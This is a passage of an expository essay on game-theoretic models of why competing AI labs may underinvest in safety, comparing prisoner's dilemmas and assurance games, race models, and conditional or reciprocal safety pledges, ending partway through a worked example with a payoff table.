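# Conditional and threshold commitments as a remedy for underinvestment in AI safety

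## Why competing labs may spend too little on safety

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Making those models safe takes money, computing power and staff time, and it slows the lab down. The lab bears this whole burden, but much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Under standard economic theory, labs will therefore invest too little in safety.

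One possible remedy is a conditional commitment, a promise to act if some condition holds. If the condition is that other parties do the same ("we will if enough of you will"), the promise is a reciprocal pledge. How much such pledges could achieve depends on what sort of problem the labs face, and people who talk about an AI "race" may mean either of two quite different problems.

### Draining a meadow

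In the 1730s, the philosopher David Hume wrote about neighbours who want to drain a meadow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits him with an explicit and general account of the difficulty they face. Suppose five households live around a wet meadow, and its water gets into all their cellars. A household that spends a day digging ditches gives up work worth $10, and each day of digging lowers the water enough to benefit every household by $4. A day's digging therefore costs $10 and produces $20 of benefit, so if all five households dig for a day, each comes out $10 ahead.

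The lower water level is a public good. Nobody can keep the households that did not dig from benefiting, and one household's dry cellar does not make another's wetter. A household that benefits without helping to dig is free riding.

A day's digging costs a household $10 and brings it back $4, however many of the other four households dig. Staying at home is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that leaves a player better off whatever the others do. If all five households reason this way, nobody digs. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A household that dug alone would lose $6.

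Games of this kind are called prisoner's dilemmas, after a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both kept silent than if they both confessed. Game theorists say that a player who keeps silent, or digs, "cooperates", and one who doesn't "defects".

In a second version of the meadow example, the only change is that the ditch is useless until it reaches the river, which takes a day's digging from every household. A finished ditch is worth $20 to each household, the same as five days of digging in the first version. The table gives one household's net gain in dollars under both versions.

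| Other households that dig | Every day's digging helps: dig | Every day's digging helps: stay home | Only a finished ditch helps: dig | Only a finished ditch helps: stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0 |

If the ditch helps only when it is finished, staying at home is no longer always a household's best choice. If the other four dig, the fifth does better by digging too. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. It is also called the stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. The economist Amartya Sen compared the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). As Hammond restates the contrast in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*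 (2008), everyone defecting is an equilibrium in both games, but the assurance game also has one in which everyone cooperates, and the players' problem is to have enough confidence in one another to reach it.

A household may find it hard to be that confident in the others. It should dig only if it thinks the chance that all four others turn up is better than even. If the neighbours decide independently, each must be at least about 84 percent likely to turn up. If each is only 50 percent likely, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen. Hume thought that two neighbours would manage such a project, because each can see that it will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand never would. By that reasoning, it is mildly encouraging that there are only a few frontier labs.

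Real cases need not match either game exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may gain by contributing when few others do, but not when many do. In its example, joining a local vigilante group may be worth the trouble where there is no police force, but a person in a country with millions of taxpayers would rather have the police without paying for them. Similarly, a lab that believed nobody else was working on some danger might take it on alone, then lose interest as soon as a rival started working on it.

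### What a promise can do

Suppose one household promises to dig if all the others do. In the case where the ditch has to reach the river, the others have good reason to believe the promise. Once the other four have dug, the household gets $20 for $10 of work, so it would dig even if it had promised nothing. The household only needs to promise so that the others know what to expect.

The same promise is worth much less in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the other four households have dug, the one that promised to dig gets $16 if it stays at home and $10 if it keeps its word. The others can foresee this, so they have no reason to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the point with another of Hume's stories, about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain from helping each other with the harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens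 first will have no reason to return the favour the next day, so the neighbour doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Taking turns doesn't help these farmers, though it would be enough by itself in a stag hunt, where the first hunter goes after the stag knowing that the second will then want to join in.

So a reciprocal pledge can solve an assurance game more or less on its own, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs something that makes it binding. In the meadow, breaking the promise has to cost the household more than the $6 it would gain. An enforceable contract or a deposit that the household would forfeit could do that. The prospect of dealing with the same neighbours for years could too, provided nobody knows which year will be the last. Labs may not be able to count on such repeated dealings. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial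 General Intelligence*, point out that the arrival of AI able to do most human work would be a one-time event that ends the game.

### What safety effort buys, and for whom

Safety effort means whatever a lab gives up for the sake of safety, and computing power ("compute") is the clearest example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among capability research (which makes models stronger), safety research and serving customers. Its reference scenario assumes 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety, though these figures are not measurements of any lab. Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers, which means selling fewer services, or from capability research, which delays the lab's next model. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because some safety research also makes models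 more capable. For a sense of scale, Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to one safety problem over four years.

Some of the benefits of a lab's safety work go to everyone. The largest is a lower risk of a disaster that any lab could cause and that would harm all labs. When a lab publishes a method for testing or controlling models, its rivals can also use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research tends to have large upfront costs as well as large spillovers, and describes what a joint research venture would supply as essentially a public good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the free-riding argument that a company gains when its competitors improve their security, because the whole industry becomes less vulnerable, but would rather they paid for the improvements.

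Other benefits of safety work go to the lab that pays for it. Customers may prefer a model they trust, and incidents are expensive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says labs may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but warns that competition may distort their calculations. So we can expect labs to make some safety effort without a pledge, but judging whether they make enough requires a standard.

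Underinvestment here means less safety effort than the labs would choose if they decided jointly, counting the costs and benefits to all of them. Suppose one of four labs is considering a $1 million safety project that would return $400,000 to that lab and $300,000 to each of its three rivals. The lab turns it down because it would lose $600,000. If the four labs decided jointly, they would fund the project, because it is worth $1.3 million to them in total.

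Society might want more safety spending than the labs would choose even together. Suppose another $1 million project is worth only $500,000 to all four labs combined but would spare the public $2 million of harm. The four labs would refuse it even if they decided jointly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of gap, in which harms fall on third parties and the cost of developing a product understates its cost to society. One of its examples is AI-made intimate imagery, which causes psychological and social harm to people depicted without their consent. A pledge among labs that worked perfectly would close only the gap between what each lab chooses alone and what the labs would choose together.

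### Rivalry and mistakes

Competition could lead labs to underinvest in safety even if their safety work had no spillovers. A lab that delays a model for more testing may lose customers, or its lead, to a rival. The lab reasonably counts this as a loss, but the labs as a group lose nothing because the rival gains what the lab gives up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of this contest on labs' speed from those of the shared hazard.

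Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because safety that customers can see wins business from rivals. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that this generally happens in a model where one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. For example, the firms might be travel agencies that each run a chatbot on the provider's AI. When a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so each agency pays for extra safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others.

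The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because its safety work improves the model for every agency but the access fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit. This is evidence that the general claim that labs underinvest in safety is too broad, and that the prediction is more reliable for safety work whose benefits spread widely than for the kind that customers notice. It is less clear how far this applies to frontier labs. The main model has a single provider, so it does not cover rivalry between labs, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason to worry about the shared hazard.

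A simpler possibility is that the labs are misjudging their own interests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that moving resources into safety would benefit each lab even on selfish grounds, and that all of them spend far too little. If he is right, part of the shortfall could be fixed without a pledge, by persuading each lab that it would gain from acting alone.

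### Which game the labs are in

Many people inside the labs do not believe it is enough for one lab to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signers wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

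The labs may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but the signers' complaint does not establish it, because cooperating alone is the worst outcome in an assurance game too. The household that digs by itself loses $10 when only a finished ditch helps, more than it loses in the dilemma. The games differ in how a lab would behave if it were sure that all its rivals had slowed down. If it would then race ahead, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and any pledge needs enforcement, but if it would slow down too, they mainly need assurance about each other. Abraham and colleagues find that either game can arise in a model of two countries, depending on whether the advantage a country gains by speeding up outweighs the shared risk.

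In the meadow example, each household either digs for a day or stays at home, whereas a lab can always put a little more or a little less effort into safety. Allowing for this is one change to the usual model. Another, independent change is to add a contribution threshold, a level that the contributors' total effort must reach before the shared benefit appears, as the ditch had to reach the river. Does the prediction of underinvestment still hold when safety effort is a matter of degree, and does it hold when there is a threshold?

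## Models in which a lab is either safe or unsafe

The simplest way to model an AI race is to let each lab choose to be either safe or unsafe. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) did this, and later papers used its model to study punishment and voluntary pledges. A few features of the model's payoffs produce both the prediction that labs will neglect safety and the finding that pledges can help.

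### The race and its payoffs

Two labs race to complete W steps of development. In each round, a lab plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe lab pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe lab pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The labs also sell products along the way, splitting a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first lab to finish wins a prize B, which the labs split equally if they tie.

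An unsafe lab risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if the lab is unsafe in every round and p/2 if it is unsafe in half of them.

The table gives a lab's average payoff per round for values the papers often use: c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. The last four columns include the prize and allow for the risk of disaster.

| Lab's choice, rival's choice | Market income less safety cost | Average payoff with the prize | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
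|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | b/2 − c = 1.0 | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Safe, unsafe | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, safe | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | b/2 = 2.0 | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 |

Han and colleagues derive predictions from these payoffs using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. They simulate a population of 100 labs that race in pairs. A lab compares its average payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. Occasionally a lab switches to a new strategy at random, which then either dies out or spreads to the whole population. The prediction is the share of time the population spends using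 each strategy.

When two strategies compete in a large population, the one that does better against a rival equally likely to use either is more likely to take over. At a 60 percent risk of disaster, an unsafe lab averages 45.9 against such a rival and a safe lab averages 25.8, so the labs end up unsafe, although they would all earn more if they were all safe.

This picture doesn't quite fit frontier labs. There are only a few of them, they can think ahead, and a lab that has permanently lost a race can't copy the winner and race again. The results seem better read as showing the direction of the incentives than as forecasts.

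### When unsafe labs win, and when that is bad

In a short race, market income is small enough relative to the prize to ignore. A safe lab then gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab that avoids disaster gets all of the prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it s times as fast. Labs therefore do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p, the probability that an unsafe lab suffers a disaster, is above 1 − 1/s. Safe strategies tend to take over if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these boundaries are 33 percent and 78 percent.

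When the risk that unsafe development causes a disaster is above 78 percent, labs are safe without any outside pressure. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, labs are unsafe and worse off for it. Below 33 percent, labs are unsafe and this is the better outcome by the paper's measure, so rules that forced them to be safe would do harm.

That last conclusion is shakier than the others because it relies on average payoffs per round. At 20 percent risk, two unsafe labs average 61.6 each and two safe ones 51. But the prize is the same size in both cases, and the unsafe labs share it after 67 rounds instead of 100. Over the whole race, each safe lab would earn about 5,100 and each unsafe lab about 4,100. So the range where being unsafe is preferable nearly disappears unless finishing sooner is valuable in itself, perhaps because the labs can then start on something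 else. The welfare measure also counts only the labs' own payoffs, not any harm to the public.

The dilemma zone covers two games. At 60 percent risk, a lab with a safe rival gains by being unsafe (a payoff of 61.0 against 51), so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, the lab loses by being unsafe (45.7 against 51), so the race is an assurance game, even though imitation still leads the labs to be unsafe. The game changes at a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent in this example. A pledge to be safe would need a penalty for breaking it only below that point.

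More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five labs instead of two, the dilemma zone stretches from 33 to 94 percent, because one unsafe lab in the group is enough to win the prize. Having only a few frontier labs may be less reassuring than Hume's reasoning about neighbours suggested.

Han and colleagues find that the boundaries for a short race don't move when a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. This added risk doesn't make the labs more careful, because a safe lab with an unsafe rival has hardly any earnings to lose. We can learn little from this about a shared hazard that would harm a lab far more than losing its income from the race.

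If the race is very long, the problem reverses. With a million steps to complete, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so labs care mainly about market income. In each round, there is a chance that customers find out a lab is unsafe and stop buying its product for that round. If that chance is one in two, safe labs tend to take over at any level of risk, even though labs would earn more when the risk is below 33 percent if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. But the size of the market doesn't depend on how fast the labs go, so they would gain only the money they save on safety, which is a weak reason for a government to want less of it.

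### Why copying a rival does not help

In many repeated games, players can keep each other cooperative by starting out cooperatively and then copying the other's last move. But Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) report in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that adding this strategy to the short version of this race does not change the dynamics or make the outcome safer.

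A copying lab loses the race in the first round, when it is safe and an unsafe rival gets half a step ahead. After that both labs are unsafe and move at the same speed, so the copying lab never catches up and gets no share of the prize. Its payoff averages about 2 per round, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get by staying safe but far less than the 51 that two safe labs get. Its retaliation barely hurts the rival, whose average payoff before allowing for disaster falls from 152.4 to 152.0.

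Copying works in a long race, where retaliation takes away income that the rival cares about. If customers never detect unsafe labs, labs that are always safe displace unsafe ones only when the risk is above 64 percent, but labs that copy their rival do so when it is above 25 percent.

Even in a short race, the result depends on which strategies are available. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy of starting out unsafe and then copying the rival, so that the lab does not fall behind in the first round. In a version of the game that lasts at least five rounds and then may end at any time, this strategy does best when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but starting out safe and then copying does best when it is 90 percent.

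### Punishing unsafe labs, or only broken promises

Since copying fails, the 2020 paper examines punishment. A safe lab can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but this also slows the safe lab. Suppose punishment slows the safe lab by 0.1 steps per round and its rival by 0.8. The safe lab then moves at 0.9 steps per round and the unsafe one at 0.7, so the safe lab overtakes its rival and wins the prize.

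Punishment this effective stops labs from being unsafe at every level of risk, including the low levels where unsafe behaviour is better by the paper's measure. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe labs with extra speed avoids it, but free riding occurs again because safe labs that accept rewards and give none do better than labs that give them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) instead models a race in which only labs that break a safety pledge are punished. Before the race, each lab decides whether it is willing to pledge to be safe, and the pledge binds only if both are willing. The pledge is therefore reciprocal, and its participation threshold, the number of parties that must join before it binds anyone, is two out of two.

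Four of the five types of lab in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, and either willing or unwilling to sign a commitment. The fifth type signs, keeps the commitment and punishes a partner that breaks it. The punishment is again a loss of speed, and either the other lab or an outside institution can impose it.

The payoffs in the table show how this could get labs out of the dilemma. Suppose a lab is safe if its rival signs and unsafe if its rival refuses. At 60 percent risk, it gets 51 with a partner that keeps the pledge and 30.8 against a rival that refuses. The refusing rival also gets 30.8, so it gains nothing by refusing. Copying couldn't achieve this. With a pledge, the lab learns what its rival intends before the race starts, so it doesn't lose the first round by being safe against an unsafe rival.

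Some labs may still cheat by signing the pledge and then behaving unsafely. Pledges greatly reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone if punishment slows cheats a lot and does little harm to the punisher, but cheats survive if punishment is inefficient. Below 33 percent risk, there is no over-regulation because labs can decline to sign and nobody punishes them for being unsafe. Above 78 percent, most labs would be safe anyway. The paper therefore concludes that voluntary commitments with sanctions give socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario it considers for a short race.

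This result favors pledges, but "socially beneficial" again refers to the labs' payoffs. Labs' freedom to refuse a pledge prevents over-regulation, but it also lets them refuse whenever the danger falls mainly on outsiders. Pledges in the model also work only if someone can detect a broken pledge and slow the offender down before it finishes the race.

Getting parties to join a commitment may be as hard as getting them to keep it. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) studies cooperation in general, treats the two as separate problems, and finds that incentives for joining matter just as much as incentives for complying. In a model with only two labs, the question of how many must join hardly arises.

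### Two countries racing to AGI

The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues is about two countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. The countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer the same fixed harm.

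Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country on the baseline strategy has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If both countries use the baseline strategy, they have equal chances and each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 84 before subtracting the harm, a gain of 24. In general, the gain is (½ − x) times the gap between the two prizes, where x is the slower country's chance of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the harm, and an assurance game otherwise.

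Even in the assurance game, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, because the model assumes the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger and improves the country's chances. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would like to relax. If a second accelerating country made disaster more likely, a country might hold back even if it expected its rival to accelerate.

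They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the baseline strategy gives better returns in the meantime, so cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off. They conclude that countries will keep accelerating unless they can check on each other and come to agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

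*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that this condition may not be hard to meet. If each side chooses only whether to build superintelligent AI, and losing control of it would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game. The harm from losing the race does not affect that figure, which depends only on what a side would do if its rival had stopped. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is less optimistic. In its models of the United States and China, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse, and only the build-up of shared catastrophic risks could lead to cooperation.

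### What a yes-or-no choice leaves out

A lab that spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, as in Gan's scenario, is neither SAFE nor UNSAFE. In the race model, a lab could be partly safe only by being safe in some rounds and not in others, and the risk would then fall in a straight line with the number of safe rounds. In practice, the first few precautions might remove most of the danger, or precautions might bring little benefit until a lab had taken nearly all of them. A prediction that labs will be unsafe could therefore mean that they do almost nothing or that they stop just short of what they would choose together, and a pledge is worth much more in the first case.

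The models also give every player the same costs and speed, so they can't show what happens when a pledge is easy to keep for a lab with a comfortable lead but ruinous for one struggling to keep up. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) allows one kind of inequality, in which a few players race against many rivals and most race against only a few. Unsafe behaviour is then much less common. But a handful of frontier labs that all compete with one another looks more like the original model, and the paper's players still all face the same costs.

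Labs in these models also can't build trust gradually, with one giving up a little speed and waiting for the other to match it before going further. Allowing smaller steps wouldn't be enough to fix this, because in the Han race a lab that finishes even slightly behind loses the whole prize. A small concession that its rival didn't match would therefore hurt it as much as a large one. Gradual steps become practical only if a lab's chance of winning also falls gradually as it slows down.

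## Models in which safety and speed are matters of degree

Models that let labs choose any amount of safety, instead of all or nothing, can still predict that labs will choose too little. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, each team picks a safety level anywhere between 0 and 1, and competition still drives that level down.

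### How safe the leader can afford to be

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level, s. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

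Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind, so it stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity e.

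For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead in a race with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect a payoff of 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from staying behind. If the top two teams are level, safety falls to zero. More teams make a close race more likely. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

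The teams gain nothing as a group by taking this risk. If they all chose full safety, the same team would win and there would be no disaster. A team's only disadvantage from choosing more safety is that it may fall behind its rivals, so competition causes the entire shortfall in safety. A rule requiring full safety from every team would therefore leave none of them worse off.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model under which the winner gives away part of its prize, so that winning matters less. If labs pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own success, the effective enmity halves, and the leader in the example doubles its safety level to 0.8. The effect is smaller if they care less about the causes. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no lab is bound by it unless its rivals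 are too. Bova and colleagues find that labs gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, but acknowledge that a winner with enough power might refuse to pay.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

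The same cutoff determines whether giving each firm more resources helps. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker result. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

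- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and a player does better by deploying first whenever πV is more than I, however large that loss is. If deployment costs 10 and the AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, players deploy once the AGI is worth more than 12.5. If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Raising the loss from disaster to 1,000 moves the upper end to 262.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

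This result depends heavily on the assumption that if a player holds back, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan also assumes that AGI becomes safer with more time for safety research. So if one player's restraint delayed deployment at all, it would reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster would matter again. The argument seems most relevant to the very end of a race between two players who are level.

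Overconfidence strengthens the incentive to rush. A player that thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows stronger as D increases. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive, as Bova and colleagues also find. As the loser's share approaches one half, the value at which players rush to deploy rises without limit.

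### Separating the contest from the shared hazard

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* works out how much the contest and the shared hazard each contribute to racing. The model covers three labs during a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. Knowledge about safety builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared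 with 33 percent if all three are tied.

A lab will accept another month of delay if the month lowers the hazard by enough. Gan adds up hazard over the whole period, and a cut of 1 percent in this sense multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01. The cut that makes a month's delay worthwhile depends on who is deciding:

- Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, it is 0.25 percent, which is the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits.
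- A lab that chooses alone, with no prize for speed, needs three times as much, or 0.75 percent. It pays for its own delay but counts only its own third of the benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
- With the prize, the lab needs another 7.5 percent, because delay hands part of its chance of winning to its rivals.

In general, the racing lab's requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the requirement is about 8.3 percent, 33 times what it is under a common rule.

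Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06 percent into research and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

The share of this gap we attribute to the contest depends on what we remove first. If the prize no longer depends on speed but labs still choose separately, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead counts all the harm from its own speed but still competes for the prize, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the harm from speed acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three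 times as large.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
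| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more than half of the gap on average. Sharing the prize, as a remedy, would do little about this externality.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50 percent research. The contest therefore plays a large role partly because Gan assumed that labs race that hard.

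No strength of contest produces that race if a full-speed takeoff would take less than about 13 months. Slowing down would then mean many more months of exposure to very dangerous models, and a lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their compute into research would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because labs would then put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

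The 69-month figure needs particular caution. Labs can finish with 0.06 percent of their compute in research only because the model assumes their compute doubles every six months regardless, growing about 2,900-fold by the end. It is doubtful that anyone would keep buying chips at that rate for labs that had nearly stopped developing models. If the common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best it can achieve is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, which is still a large improvement but a much smaller one.

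### When one lab slows down alone

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as when the rule binds all three labs. Most of this reduction comes directly from having one fewer lab racing. The model's figures imply that risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had not reacted.

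Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow one firm's example. In their model, rivals should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution, and this can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is small. The baseline case is exactly on the boundary between the two. So it is unclear from theory whether other labs would follow one that slowed down first.

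A pledge by all three labs to keep to the common pace would not hold without enforcement. At that pace, another month of delay cuts the hazard by 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent that would make the delay worthwhile to a lab, so each lab would gain by speeding up. This is a prisoner's dilemma in the sense that a lab would speed up even if it were sure its rivals had slowed down.

Pledging more safety research would not slow the labs either. If every lab had to give safety 25 percent of its compute instead of 5, racing labs would raise capability research to the remaining 75 percent, and risk would fall only to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates this reaction, because the extra compute comes from serving customers and labs in the model lose nothing by having no customers left. Still, the result is a reason to ask whether a safety pledge also limits speed. The White House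 Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

In the model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, each lab's research would speed up all of them equally and none could get ahead. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

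### Firms that can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time to any level from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees what the other is doing.

The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this level. Above it, the firms risk a disaster that ends both their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance. Fudenberg and Koh call the level a safety threshold, but it is not a contribution threshold, since the firms cannot raise it and can only reduce the risk by slowing down.

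Firms also earn profits continuously, with no finishing line. A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it gains and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival gains.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the safe level rises at half of full speed. The discount rate is 3, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is above the safe level. Both firms start at the safe level. Each can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing only as fast as the safe level. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits relative to its current profits if neither firm ever changes its speed.

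| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

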